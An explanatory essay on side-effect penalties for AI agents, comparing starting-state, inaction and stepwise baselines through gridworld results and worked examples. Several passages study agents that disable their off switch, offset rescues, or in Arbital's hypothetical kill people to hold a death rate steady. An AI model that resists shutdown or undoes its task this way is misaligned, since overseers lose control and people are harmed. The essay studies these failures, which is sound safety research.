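An agent with no task should have nothing to gain by departing from the baseline policy, because any possible gain would give it a reason to interfere.

A world with two states, x₀ and x₁, is enough to produce such an incentive. The world starts in x₀. Action a moves it permanently to x₁, and action b keeps it in x₀. The baseline policy always takes a. In the restaurant, x₀ is the dish on the belt, x₁ is the empty dish, and b holds the belt still. The two possible future tasks are to be in x₀ (task 0) and to be in x₁ (task 1).

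From x₀, the agent can do either task, at once or one step later, so their values are 1 and γ. From x₁, it can do only task 1, so the values are 0 and 1. Adding up the auxiliary rewards over time gives

W(always a) = r_aux(x₀) + γβ · F(1)

W(always b) = r_aux(x₀) + γβ · (F(0) + γ · F(1))

The second total is larger whenever

F(0) > (1 − γ) · F(1)

With γ = 0.9, β = 1 and both tasks equally likely, the agent collects 0.545 if it lets the world change and 0.95 if it prevents the change. The incentive to prevent it disappears only if task 1 is at least ten times as likely as task 0, or a hundred times with γ = 0.99. An agent that values future tasks will nearly always prevent the change, because staying in x₀ delays task 1 by one step, while moving to x₁ permanently rules out task 0.

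Krakovna and colleagues prove that, with the second agent added, no policy beats the baseline policy in a world without chance. On AXRP, Krakovna calls the definition a candidate and agrees with a limitation raised by the interviewer, Daniel Filan. The definition requires the baseline policy to be best when there is no task, but it doesn't rank the other policies, and that ranking matters once the agent has a task and has to depart from the baseline.

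### A fire on the belt

Now suppose the belt carries a burning cloth instead of sushi, and a stack of paper napkins sits at the end where the customer was. If the cloth reaches the napkins, the restaurant burns down. The agent's task is still to reach its goal square, and the two routes are still equally long.

With the starting-state baseline and relative reachability, the agent pushes the cloth off the belt, because a fire would make every state with an intact restaurant unreachable and so raise the penalty. The two-state example gives the same result if x₀ is the restaurant before the fire and x₁ is the burnt restaurant, since the inequality contains only γ and the probabilities of the two tasks. The agent therefore prevents the fire for the same reason that it takes a customer's lunch.

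Under the formal definition, this rescue also counts as interference, because the agent departs from the baseline policy for a purpose outside its task. The definition applies whether or not the process was worth stopping, so calling the rescue interference is not a criticism. A baseline that gives the agent no reason to stop the customer from eating also gives it no reason to save the restaurant.

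The starting-state baseline should therefore work best where most change is damage. In a museum storeroom, paint fades, pipes leak and moths eat the textiles, so an agent that resists change will usually be doing what its owners want. In a restaurant kitchen, the same agent would interfere with everyone's work. People arrange processes as well as objects to suit themselves, so the assumption that they have arranged the world to their liking doesn't justify the baseline in a restaurant. The sushi belt is there to carry food to customers, and stopping it disturbs that arrangement more than letting the food disappear does.

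The absolute value in attainable utility can also make an agent resist improvements. Suppose workers are repairing a bridge that will let the agent reach more places. When the bridge opens, the agent's ability to pursue other goals will rise above its starting level. The formula penalizes that rise as a deviation, so the agent has a reason to obstruct the repair. Relative reachability ignores gains, so it creates no such reason.

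One remedy is to give some states more weight than others. Krakovna and colleagues suggest in the 2018 paper that designers could learn these weights from human feedback. With a high weight on states where the restaurant stands and almost none on states where the sushi is uneaten, even the starting-state baseline would give the right result in both cases. But then someone has to supply the judgement that the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary. Lindner and colleagues argue that current deviation measures need some such notion of value. Krakovna says on AXRP that an impact measure probably can't be useful if it ignores human preferences altogether, though she doesn't think it has to.

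### Being switched off is a change too

Turner objected to comparing outcomes with the *current* state of the world, a different baseline from the starting state, because an agent that resists other people's actions might also resist being switched off.

The commenter on Krakovna's post who had proposed the comparison thought the agent would have the least impact by allowing the shutdown, since resisting would go against someone's will. The formula for attainable utility shows why Turner disagreed. Suppose the agent could currently earn an average of 8 points across its set of reward functions. Once it is off, it can earn nothing, so shutdown changes the average by 8. If resisting the person at the switch changes the average by only 1, the agent gets a smaller penalty for resisting than for allowing the shutdown.

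With the starting-state baseline, none of the penalties Krakovna and colleagues tested led the agent to disable its off switch, although the same objection seems to apply, since the agent was running at the start too. This comes from the one experiment they report on the question, a small game in which the switch would end the game before the agent reaches its goal unless the agent disables it. They think the agent probably left the switch alone because disabling it is irreversible and therefore carries a penalty of its own.

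That result is only weak evidence against Turner's objection. In this game, being switched off ends the episode, so the agent is not penalized for anything that happens afterwards. Turner's argument concerns an agent that counts being switched off as a loss of future abilities. If such an agent could resist shutdown in an easily undone way, such as moving out of reach of the switch, the penalty that protected the switch in the experiment might not be enough to stop it.

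## Measuring change from an untouched world: the rescued vase

An agent that measures change from the starting state takes the customer's sushi because it was uneaten when the agent started. To avoid this, the agent can instead compare the world with the *inaction baseline*, the state the world would be in now if the agent had taken the no-op at every step since the start. After t steps, this baseline is the starting state with the inaction function I applied t times, so it differs from the starting state only where there is drift.

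In the sushi restaurant, the customer eats the sushi in the comparison world too. An agent that leaves the dish alone therefore has a deviation of 0, and taking the dish can't reduce it.

The agent is no longer penalized for changes it didn't cause, but it is penalized for stopping them, even when stopping them is its task.

### A rescue that costs more the longer it lasts

Krakovna and colleagues built a second conveyor-belt game to show this. The belt carries a vase, which breaks if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt, the game lasts 20 steps, and moving carries no penalty. People would want the agent to take the vase off the belt and leave it off.

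In the comparison world nobody touches the vase, so it breaks. From then on, an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent is penalized for it at every step. The agent can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break. Undoing an effect of its own earlier action to return to the baseline is called *offsetting*.

Suppose the vase breaks at step 4 in the untouched world, and the agent receives a penalty p for each step at which the vase is whole in one world and broken in the other. If the agent rescues the vase and leaves it safe, it receives the penalty at steps 4 to 20, for a total of 17p. If it puts the vase back so that the vase breaks at step 6, it receives the penalty only at steps 4 and 5, for a total of 2p.

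| What the agent does | Total score | With p = 1 | With p = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rescues the vase and leaves it safe | 50 − 17p | 33 | −35 |
| Rescues the vase, then lets it break at step 6 | 50 − 2p | 48 | 40 |

Putting the vase back scores 15p more than leaving it safe, so it is the better plan for any positive p. Raising the reward doesn't change this, because the agent collects it either way. Tuning the penalty doesn't either, because putting the vase back is the best plan when p is below 25 and doing nothing is best when p is above 25. Once p exceeds 2.94, leaving the vase safe is even worse than never rescuing it. A longer game widens the 15p gap, since leaving the vase safe adds another p to the penalty at every additional step.

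The same problem arises with the burning cloth in the restaurant example. An agent that earns points for taking the cloth off the belt would have a reason to put it back afterwards, because the restaurant burns down in the comparison world.

### Which penalties led to offsetting

Krakovna and colleagues tested eight versions of the penalty in this game. The versions differ in which deviation measure they use, whether they discount states that take longer to reach, and whether they count only losses or both losses and gains.

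With the starting-state baseline, all eight agents did well, since the vase is whole in the starting state too. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98 out of 1, because it had no reason to put the vase back. The table shows the results for the inaction baseline, along with those from the box and off-switch games in the previous section.

| Deviation measure, with the inaction baseline | Puts the vase back? | Leaves the box stuck? | Disables the off switch? |
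|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | No | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability, discounted, losses only | Yes | No | Yes |
| Relative reachability, discounted, gains and losses | Yes | No | No |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, losses only | No | No | Yes |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, gains and losses | Yes | No | No |
| Attainable utility, discounted, losses only | Sometimes | No | Yes |
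| Attainable utility, discounted, gains and losses | Yes | No | No |

Undiscounted relative reachability avoids offsetting if it counts only losses of reachability, because the rescue is reversible. Suppose the game has 100 states, 50 with the vase whole and 50 with it broken. In the comparison world, where the agent does nothing, the vase breaks and only the 50 broken states remain reachable. An agent that has rescued the vase can still reach those 50 by putting the vase back and waiting, and it can also reach the 50 states with the vase whole. It has lost access to no states, so its deviation is already 0 and putting the vase back would not lower it.

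Either of the other settings brings the penalty back. If gains count, the 50 extra states give a deviation of 0.5. If the measure discounts with γ = 0.99 and the broken states are four steps further away for the agent with the intact vase, each is up to 1 − 0.99⁴ = 0.039 less reachable, and the average deviation is about 0.02. Even with the smallest weight that Krakovna and colleagues tried, β = 0.1, putting the vase back would then reduce the agent's penalty by about 0.03 points. That reduction, though tiny next to the reward of 50, is enough reason to put the vase back, because the agent already has the reward and nothing else in its score favours leaving the vase alone.

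They suspect that the result for attainable utility was mixed because learning had not fully converged, so it is probably not a real exception.

But a penalty that ignores reversible changes lets the agent leave a room in disorder as long as somebody could tidy it. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that a penalty meant to discourage reversible changes as well needs the stepwise baseline instead. The penalty also still applies to irreversible rescues. If the agent had sealed the vase in an unbreakable case, it could no longer reach the states in which the vase is broken, and it would be penalized for that until the end of the game.

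In the off-switch game, the three penalties that count only losses, including the one that had solved the vase and box games, led the agent to disable the switch. This is probably because an agent that does nothing gets switched off, so it has few options in the comparison world. Disabling the switch is then a gain in options, which these penalties ignore. The result may depend on how the game represents being switched off, since Krakovna and colleagues say it does not hold in another game where the interrupted agent gets stuck and the episode continues. Still, none of the eight penalties passed all three tests with the inaction baseline.

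### Undoing the task and tidying up after it

Suppose the agent has to move a chair to reach the belt. In the comparison world, the chair is in its old place and the vase is broken. The same penalty therefore gives the agent a reason both to put the chair back and to break the vase, though people would want only the first.

In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues distinguish the two cases by whether the effect is part of the task's objective. Saving the vase is the objective, so undoing the rescue would defeat the purpose. Moving the chair is only a by-product of how the agent does the task, like opening a door on the way to a shop, and the agent should put the chair back. A baseline that removes all offsetting therefore also fails, because the agent then leaves the chair in the middle of the room.

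Lindner and colleagues explain why the harmful kind arises so easily. A designer usually rewards a sign that the task is complete, such as the vase leaving the belt. People want the task done because of its consequences, such as having a whole vase tomorrow, but nobody can list and reward all of them. The unlisted consequences bring no reward but still differ from the baseline, so the agent is only penalized for them.

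The harm can be much worse than a broken vase. Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes an AI that has to cure cancer while changing the world as little as possible. If the world's death rate is one of the quantities the AI tries to leave unchanged, it has a reason to kill enough people to bring the rate back up. Similarly, an AI that has to paint cars pink might stop their owners from noticing the new colour.

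An impact penalty could exempt everything that follows from completing the task, but Arbital objects that this allows too much. If the pink paint consists of tiny self-copying machines, their spread also follows from painting the cars. People can tell this spread apart from acceptable consequences because they dread it, but a measure that did the same would need to know what people value, and impact penalties were meant to work without that knowledge.

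Arbital considers a neutral way to separate them, based on how typical they are of the task. Nearly every way of painting a car pink leads its owner to notice, while very few lead to machines that spread. The agent would then be free to cause the typical consequences of a task but not the unusual ones. But people who asked an AI to shut down a nuclear power station would want it to err towards preventing a release of radioactivity, rather than aim for the typical consequences of a shutdown.

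Naiff and Goel judge offsetting partly by how soon it happens. An agent that needs a temporary change, such as an open door, should usually undo it soon afterwards, and they think even unwanted offsetting may not do too much harm over a short period. Reversing an old change is more dangerous because other people may have made plans that depend on it. If an agent drained a marsh twenty years ago and a village now stands there, the inaction baseline still gives the agent a reason to flood the village.

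They therefore suggest a compromise in which the agent plans its actions for a limited period and compares the result with doing nothing for that period only. The village would then be safe, since it already exists when each new comparison starts. But the agent could still offset within the period, and it would ignore harm that arrives afterward. In the vase game, a period of 20 steps would change nothing.

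### Rewarding the agent for as long as the vase is safe

Despite the offsetting problem, Krakovna and colleagues recommend the inaction baseline in a 2020 paper, mainly because the stepwise baseline can miss delayed damage. The bonus for future tasks they introduce there does not prevent offsetting by itself. In a deterministic world, it creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

Krakovna and colleagues propose changing the task reward. The designer rewards the agent at every step at which the task is complete, for example while the vase is intact, instead of only once when the vase leaves the belt. They argue that this is a fair demand on the designer, because specifying which effects belong to the task is part of specifying what the agent should do.

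The sums change as follows if the agent earns q for every step at which the vase is whole.

| What the agent does | Steps with a whole vase | Total score | Gain over doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 3q | 0 |
| Rescues the vase and leaves it safe | 20 | 20q − 17p | 17(q − p) |
| Rescues the vase, then lets it break at step 6 | 5 | 5q − 2p | 2(q − p) |

Leaving the vase safe is best if q is greater than p, and doing nothing is best if q is smaller. Offsetting is never the best plan, so the repair works completely in this game, provided the reward per step exceeds the penalty per step.

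Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to it. The first is that states in which the task is complete can also contain damage, and a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may be large enough to make the agent accept that damage. Suppose p is 5, and the agent can reach the vase only by knocking over a shelf of glasses, which adds a penalty of 4 points for each of the 17 steps. With q = 6, the rescue loses 17 × (6 − 5 − 4) = −51 points, so the agent leaves both the vase and the glasses alone. With q = 10, the rescue gains 17 points, so the agent smashes the glasses. A designer who would rather keep the glasses has to choose q between 5 and 9, which requires knowing in advance how large the penalty for the damage will be.

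Their next objection is that many tasks have no completed state. An agent that runs a chemical plant earns reward for every tonne it produces, but the job is never finished, so the designer can't start rewarding the agent for keeping it finished.

The third objection is that continuing rewards give the agent a new reason to resist being switched off. With q = 10 and p = 5, each further step with a safe vase is worth 5 points, so an agent that expects the game to end at step 10 if someone switches it off would lose 50 points. Under the original reward, an agent with a safe vase could expect only penalties and would have gained from an early end. Any agent that earns rewards over time has some reason to keep running, so this objection isn't specific to impact penalties, but the repair creates the problem in a game that didn't have it.

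The second objection seems the most serious of the three. A designer can adjust q, and may have other ways to protect the off switch, but can't reward a completed state that doesn't exist. Lindner and colleagues conclude that offsetting is an unsolved problem and that researchers need a new baseline.

### Restarting the comparison at each reward

In her post as Vika, Krakovna also proposes a fix for designers who can't change the reward in this way. Whenever the agent receives a task reward, the comparison world restarts from the current state and continues without the agent.

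Suppose the agent takes the vase off the belt at step 2 and receives its 50 points. From then on, the vase stands safely beside the belt in the comparison world. Leaving it there incurs no penalty, so the agent keeps all 50 points. If it puts the vase back and the vase breaks at step 6, the two worlds differ from step 6 to step 20. The agent then scores 50 − 15p, so the penalty now discourages it from undoing the rescue.

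A newsletter summary that Rohin Shah posted in the comments first described the rewarded state itself as the new baseline. Krakovna corrected this, explaining that the comparison world only starts from the rewarded state and then continues as it would if the agent did nothing. If the baseline stayed fixed at the rewarded state, it would be a starting-state baseline again, and the agent would have a reason to interfere with whatever changed after its reward.

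The method requires rewards to be rare. Designers often add small rewards along the way to help an agent learn, and each of these would restart the comparison. With a reward at every step, the method would amount to the stepwise inaction baseline. Restarting can also leave by-products in place. If the chair is still in the middle of the room when the reward arrives, it is there in the new comparison world too, so the agent has no further reason to put it back. Krakovna adds that, at each restart and at the end, the agent still needs inaction rollouts, which predict what would happen if it did nothing from then on. With these, the penalty would include damage that the agent has set in motion but that has not yet happened.

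Lindner and colleagues suggest using a *causal graph*, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. When a task has a definite goal, the designer marks it in the graph and forbids the agent to interfere with the goal's effects, but lets the agent offset everything else. In the vase game, an arrow runs from the goal, "vase off the belt", to "vase whole", so the agent may not break the vase. The agent may put the chair back, because no arrow runs from the goal to the chair.

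The graph might also distinguish Arbital's two kinds of pink paint if it represents a car's colour and the paint's contents separately, because only the colour is the goal and the copying machines come from the contents. The power station is a harder case, because if shutting it down releases radioactivity, the release is an effect of the goal and the rule would forbid the agent to prevent it. Someone also has to supply the graph, and Lindner and colleagues leave open how to extend the idea to tasks without a definite goal.

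### Working out what the untouched world would look like

An agent that uses the inaction baseline has to predict what the world would be like if it had done nothing. In the 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect model of the effects of doing nothing. In the 2020 experiments, the agents learned these effects by trying it, and assumed that nothing would change in any state where they hadn't yet tried it. The results were similar to those with an exact model, but the games were small enough to explore thoroughly. In a large world, an agent making this assumption would predict no change wherever it had never tried waiting.

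The agent also has to count the steps, because the comparison state depends on both the elapsed time and the current state. Standard learning methods are designed for penalties that depend only on the current state. Krakovna suggests sampling a single state from the predicted course of inaction and using it throughout. Another option is to compute one penalty at the start by comparing the agent's whole plan with inaction, but then the agent needs a model of all its actions, not just the no-op.

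Even a correct prediction of the untouched world can be misleading when there are other agents. Arbital describes two AIs with the same task, each of which would do it if the other did nothing. The world would be almost the same if only one of them were absent, so each counts its own impact as close to zero, however much they change together.

When chance plays a part, the untouched world has many possible versions, and comparing the actual world with just one of them produces large differences that the agent did not cause. If 100 squares are each alive 30 per cent of the time, independently of one another, two snapshots from separate runs will differ in 42 squares on average, even if nobody intervened in either run.

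Wainwright and Eckersley faced this problem in the SafeLife levels with spawners. They use the inaction baseline to score agents after an episode, but compare distributions of states instead of single states:

1. They run a copy of the level without the agent for as long as the agent's episode lasted, then record 1,000 further states.
2. They record 1,000 states after the end of the agent's own episode.
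3. For each set, they calculate how often each square contains each type of cell.
4. They measure how far apart the two resulting maps are.

The last step uses the *earth-mover distance*, the least work needed to turn one map into the other, as if the densities were piles of earth. Moving a cell by one square adds 0.20 to the distance, moving it by five squares adds 0.76, and no move adds more than 1. Creating or deleting a cell adds 1. A slightly shifted pattern therefore adds much less to the distance than a destroyed one.

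If nothing is random, the distance between two untouched runs is exactly zero. With spawners, the distance is about 10 per cent of the average number of randomly changing cells. For the 100 squares above, that would be about 3 cells, compared with 42 for single snapshots. The method assumes that one long run passes through the same mix of states as many separate runs would. Wainwright and Eckersley think this holds well enough in SafeLife, where patterns settle down or regrow in far fewer than 1,000 steps. It would be a poor assumption for a house that can burn down, because the house would not return to its earlier state.

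This measure is meant only for testing. It takes a lot of computation, and an agent trained on it would learn to satisfy the test instead of avoiding side effects in general.

Comparing distributions also misses some differences that a comparison with one particular course of events would reveal. If the visitor knocks over a vase 10 per cent of the time, an agent that always blocks the visitor and then breaks the vase itself in 10 per cent of cases produces the same distribution of broken vases as an agent that does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues want a comparison with what this particular visitor was going to do, which would tell the two agents apart.

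### When every action looks enormous

In a *chaotic* world, tiny differences grow into large ones. In weather, the standard example, a small movement of air today can change where a storm forms months later. Lindner and colleagues argue that in such a world an agent that does anything ends up far from the inaction baseline. Every action then receives a large penalty, and only the no-op avoids one.

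Suppose a careful way of doing a task earns 50 points and a careless way earns 51, and chaos gives both the maximum deviation of 1. With β = 60, both score below zero, so the agent does nothing. With β = 40, they score 10 and 11, so the agent chooses the careless way. No value of β makes it choose the careful way, because the penalty is the same for both.

Lindner and colleagues emphasize the first outcome, in which the penalty pushes the agent into inaction. Arbital emphasizes the second, in which the agent is going to rearrange the whole atmosphere anyway, so the penalty doesn't discourage it from steering a hurricane somewhere useful. Both outcomes follow from a penalty that no longer distinguishes between actions, and β determines which one occurs.

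Sensitivity matters less if it affects only unusual actions. An agent that never fires a weapon because the consequences are unpredictable can still do most jobs, as Lindner and colleagues point out, but an agent that can't move without a huge penalty is useless. They also expect the problem to grow as agents improve. A weak agent's penalty stays small because it doesn't foresee that its footsteps will alter the weather, while an agent that predicted this would stop walking. Making agents worse at prediction wouldn't solve the problem, because they need to predict side effects to avoid them.

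A partial remedy is to describe the world more coarsely, for instance by average temperature instead of the position of each molecule. But even a coarse description can include some chaotic effects, such as whether it rains on a given day, and an advanced agent might replace the description with a finer one. Naiff and Goel would count only effects that the agent can predict. A concern raised on Arbital is that an agent could then release poison freely as long as it didn't know whom the poison would hurt.

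Lindner and colleagues suggest a method that may answer that worry. It compares the probability of each state given the agent's actions with its probability given inaction, averaging over all disturbances that don't come from the agent. Many other things disturb the weather anyway, so the chance of rain on a particular day next year is about the same whether or not the agent takes a walk. Poison in a river would still count because it raises the expected number of deaths, even if nobody can name the victims. Lindner and colleagues knew of no penalty that used this idea, although SafeLife's scoring method is similar.

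An agent with such a penalty could walk across a room without being penalized for its effect on the weather, but it would still have a reason to put the vase back on the belt. The vase is certain to break in the untouched world and certain to survive if the agent leaves it safe, so averaging over other disturbances doesn't reduce the difference.

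## Measuring change one step at a time: delayed harm and defaults that crash

An agent that compares the world with one it never touched has a reason to put the rescued vase back on the belt, because it is penalized for the rescue at every later step. The *stepwise inaction baseline* removes that reason. It is the state the world would be in now if the agent had taken the no-op instead of its last action. If the world was in state s one step ago, the baseline is I(s). The actual state and the baseline both include the effects of everything the agent did before then, so only its last action can make them differ.

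In the vase game, suppose the agent loses P points whenever one of its actions changes whether the vase will survive. Taking the vase off the belt earns 50 points and loses P. At the next step, the comparison starts with the vase beside the belt, where it will stay if the agent does nothing, so leaving it there adds no further penalty. Putting it back would change its fate again and lose another P. Leaving the vase safe therefore scores 50 − P, while putting it back scores 50 − 2P, so offsetting is worse for any positive P.

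The stepwise baseline also gives an agent no reason to undo its older changes. An agent that drained a marsh twenty years ago has no reason to flood the village that now stands there, since the village is in both of the worlds being compared. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced this baseline and linked each baseline to an assumption about how the world comes to suit people. The starting-state baseline assumes that the world already suited them when the agent started. The inaction baseline assumes that the processes under way then would have made it suit them. The stepwise baseline assumes that people and processes keep adjusting the world in response to what the agent does.

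### Looking past the next step

The simplest version of this baseline misses delayed harm. In an example from Krakovna's post, an agent drops a vase from a high building. Just after the agent lets go, the vase is intact both in the actual world, where it is falling, and in the baseline world, where the agent is still holding it. When the vase reaches the ground several steps later, the comparison starts from a vase that is about to land, so it breaks in both worlds and the agent is never penalized for breaking it.

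Inaction rollouts fix this problem by predicting what would follow from a given state if the agent did nothing from then on. The agent compares a rollout from the state its action led to with a rollout from the baseline state. The vase breaks in the first rollout but not in the second, so the agent is penalized as soon as it lets go.

Krakovna and colleagues take a weighted average over all the steps of a rollout. If V(s) is the value of state s, its rollout value is

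RV(s) = (1 − γ) · [V(s) + γ · V(I(s)) + γ² · V(I(I(s))) + …]

Suppose a whole vase is worth 1, a broken one is worth 0, and γ is 0.9. If the vase breaks on the third idle step after the agent lets go, the rollout value is 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = 0.271. The value is 1 if the vase is still in the agent's hand, so the penalty for letting go is 0.729. If the fall takes twenty steps, the penalty is only 0.12, because later harm counts for less. Turner and colleagues instead compare the two rollouts at a single later step, which is easier to compute but ignores whatever happens after that step.

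Attainable utility already looks ahead in its own way. Turner and colleagues define it with *Q-values*. For a reward function r, Q_r(s, a) is the most reward the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and then acted as well as possible. Their penalty is

penalty(s, a) = sum over all reward functions r of |Q_r(s, a) − Q_r(s, no-op)|

Since the agent can't catch a falling vase, the reward it could earn by putting flowers in that vase drops as soon as it lets go. This formula therefore detects the damage without a rollout. It misses outcomes that the agent's next action could still change.

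Suppose somebody will switch the agent off unless it disables the off switch within two steps, and the penalty uses a single reward function, which gives 1 for every step the agent stays on. With γ = 0.996, disabling the switch at the first step has a Q-value of 1/(1 − γ) = 250. The no-op has a Q-value of 249, because the agent could still disable the switch one step later. The single-step penalty for disabling the switch is the difference, which is only 1. With a rollout, the agent also does nothing at the next step, so it gets switched off in the comparison world and the penalty is about 250.

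### Tests with five small games

Turner and colleagues tested their method in five grid games of up to 20 steps. The agent earned 1 point for completing its task, and a performance score hidden from the agent subtracted 2 points for a particular side effect. The penalty used 30 randomly generated reward functions. Most of the agents planned ahead with a perfect model of the game. In the offsetting test, the agent had to take a vase off a conveyor belt. In the interference test, a pallet was moving towards a person, and the agent could stop it on the way to its goal.

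The table gives the results for these two games and for an off-switch game. All but the last two agents use attainable utility.

| Agent | Puts the vase back? | Stops the pallet? | Disables the off switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise baseline with rollouts | No | No | No |
| Stepwise baseline without rollouts | No | No | Yes |
| Stepwise baseline with rollouts, counting only losses | No | No | Yes |
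| Inaction baseline | Yes | No | No |
| Starting-state baseline | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability with the inaction baseline | Yes | No | Yes |
| No penalty | No | No | Yes |

The agents in the first and fourth rows differ only in their baseline, so the inaction baseline caused the fourth to put the vase back. The agent with no penalty also left the vase alone, so a good result in this test means only that the penalty didn't introduce a new fault. The first agent also passed the remaining two tests, in which it had to avoid pushing a box into a corner and bumping into a person. In the vase game of Krakovna and colleagues, all eight versions of the penalty avoided offsetting once they used the stepwise baseline.

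In the off-switch column, as in the earlier off-switch game, an agent penalized only for losses disables the switch, which is why Turner and colleagues count gains as well. In this game, the agent can't reach its goal without disabling the switch, so the best result is to leave the task unfinished.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied the method to SafeLife, the larger game with spawners that keep creating new cells. They used the single-step comparison, without rollouts, and only one auxiliary reward function, which a small neural network produced after random exploration. Their score measures the damage to existing patterns at the end of an episode and doesn't measure offsetting separately.

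In the task with spawners, the agent with the attainable utility penalty earned 111 per cent of the reward of an agent without a penalty and did 39 per cent of the damage. An agent penalized for every cell that differed from its starting state usually earned no reward and wandered erratically. This is some evidence for the stepwise baseline when the environment drifts, but the two penalties also measured deviation differently. In tasks without spawners, the starting-state penalty often led to less damage than the attainable utility penalty, which in one task reduced damage by only a quarter. When Turner and colleagues made the attainable utility penalty strong enough, the agent stopped moving.

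### Paying for harm and then letting it happen

Rollouts penalize the agent for delayed harm when it takes the action that would cause it, but they don't give the agent a reason to prevent the harm afterwards. In an example from the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent must open the front door of a house to go to a shop. Wind will then knock over a vase inside unless the agent closes the door behind it.

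When the agent opens the door, the rollout predicts that the vase will break, since an agent that does nothing from then on won't close the door. The agent receives the penalty for the broken vase at that moment, whatever it does next. Once it is outside with the door open, the broken vase is the default outcome and adds no further penalty. Closing the door takes an extra step and doesn't cancel the earlier penalty, so the agent leaves the door open.

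The inaction baseline compares the outcome with a world where the agent is still in the house and the vase is whole. A broken vase would then count against the agent, which gives it a reason to close the door. Closing the door is the desirable kind of offsetting, which the stepwise baseline removes along with the harmful kind.

The stakes are higher in an example from a post by Krakovna, writing as Vika. An agent has to drive a car along a straight road from A to B and earns a reward of R on arrival. Once the car has accelerated, it keeps a constant speed if the agent does nothing. Further along, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. The agent should stop, then accelerate again when the road is clear.

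Let P be the penalty for the pedestrian's death. The agent incurs P when it first accelerates, because the car drives through the light in the rollout. At the light, driving on is the no-op, so it adds no penalty. Stopping adds a further penalty q, for the delay and any departure from the default. The table compares the agent's three plans.

| Plan | Score | R = 50, P = 20, q = 5 | R = 50, P = 60, q = 15 |
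|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drive and run the light | R − P | 30 | −10 |
| Drive and stop at the light | R − P − q | 25 | −25 |

The agent runs the light if P is smaller than R and never sets off if P is larger. As long as q is positive, no value of P makes stopping the best plan, because both ways of driving include the same P. With the inaction baseline, the car is still at A in the comparison world and the pedestrian is alive, so the agent is penalized for the death only if it runs the light.

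One could try to cancel the penalty P when the agent prevents the harm. In the example with P = 20, stopping would then score 50 − 5 = 45, and the agent would stop. But under the same rule, the agent would incur P for rescuing the vase from the belt, then cancel it by putting the vase back. The stepwise baseline was meant to prevent this offsetting. Cancelling the penalty works only if somebody specifies which of its changes the agent should reverse.

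In the comments on the post, Stuart Armstrong argued that the example also shows a need to distinguish effects by their meaning, because a dead pedestrian is terrible and a startled pigeon is not. Krakovna replied that the agent should have a reason to undo either effect, and that the deviation measure should make the pedestrian count for more, because killing someone removes many more options than making a pigeon fly away. She is right about the cause of this fault, since a larger penalty for a death doesn't help if the agent has already incurred it before reaching the light.

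### When doing nothing means a crash

In the red-light example, the default becomes harmful only because the agent accelerated earlier. In other tasks, the default is harmful nearly all the time. Krakovna and colleagues mention a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any point leads to a crash. Suppose the agent spills coffee in the car. The rollout from that action and the rollout from the baseline both end in a wreck with coffee all over the seats, so the agent receives no penalty for the spill. The same is true of any other damage that the crash would have caused.

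Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a highway, where doing nothing probably ends in a crash. They consider this particularly troublesome for the stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing from the current state, when the car is already moving. The inaction baseline would be safe if the car was parked when the agent started, but it has the same problem if the agent took over from a human driver while the car was moving.

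Ignoring the coffee is the smaller problem if the penalty also counts gains. Suppose the agent could earn an average of 8 points across its auxiliary reward functions while the car is intact, and 0 after a crash. Each time it steers round a bend, it raises that average from 0 to 8 compared with doing nothing. With β = 0.1, the penalty for each bend is 0.8 points. A drive with 100 bends therefore incurs 80 points in penalties, more than a reward of 50 for arriving, so the agent scores better by letting the car crash at the first bend than by driving well. Penalizing only losses would remove the penalty for steering, but it would also give the agent no reason to leave its off switch alone.

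Rollouts make this problem worse. On a gentle bend, the agent can usually skip one correction and make up for it at the next step, so a single-step comparison gives steering only a small penalty. A rollout assumes that the agent never steers again, so it treats each small correction as if it prevented a crash. Rollouts make it possible to detect delayed harm, such as the vase falling from the building, but they also cause routine control to be counted as a large impact.

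Ordinary traffic shows how far this is from what people mean by impact. If every driver is compared with one who suddenly goes limp at the wheel, each of them counts as constantly rescuing everyone nearby. Comparing them with drivers who never left home is also odd, because the roads would then be empty, and every other car would have an impact on you by stopping you from driving at 120 miles an hour. Most people would compare a driver with what they expected that driver to do, so that normal driving has almost no impact and going limp has a large one.

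The formula gives the no-op a penalty of zero whatever the default is, so an agent that only watches while harm unfolds scores zero impact. Turner and colleagues count this as an advantage because a penalty for not acting could push the agent to interfere, but having no such penalty also removes one possible reason for the agent to help.

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* tests an agent that has to reach a goal in a small grid containing breakable vats. In some layouts, a person is trapped in one of the vats. In the simplest of these, the occupied vat stands on the shortest route to the goal. At the end of training, an agent with no side-effect penalty smashed the vat as a shortcut, and so freed the person, in 98.7 per cent of episodes. An agent with a penalty that used the stepwise baseline freed the person in 0.3 per cent.

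Nobody's condition worsens in this game while the agent waits, so it doesn't test drift. But the penalty did discourage a rescue that the unpenalized agent carried out by accident. Adding a reward for improving the trapped person's situation raised the rescue rate to 99.8 per cent. Like the penalty, this reward compares the agent's action with the no-op, but it adds points for changes that help the other person. The stepwise baseline is therefore compatible with rescue if the agent is also rewarded for helping.

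### Plans that are safe only if the agent finishes them

Rollouts assume that the agent does nothing after its current action. Lindner and colleagues object that an agent can then jump but can't include its landing in the prediction. They suggest that the rollout follow a policy other than inaction, such as the agent's current one.

A good reason to keep the pessimistic prediction is that an impact measure should arguably penalize any plan that would do great harm if somebody disabled the agent halfway through. People may need to switch an agent off at any moment, which is dangerous if its plans are harmless only when complete. Such plans are also more likely to go wrong by accident, since a single failed step can cause the harm.

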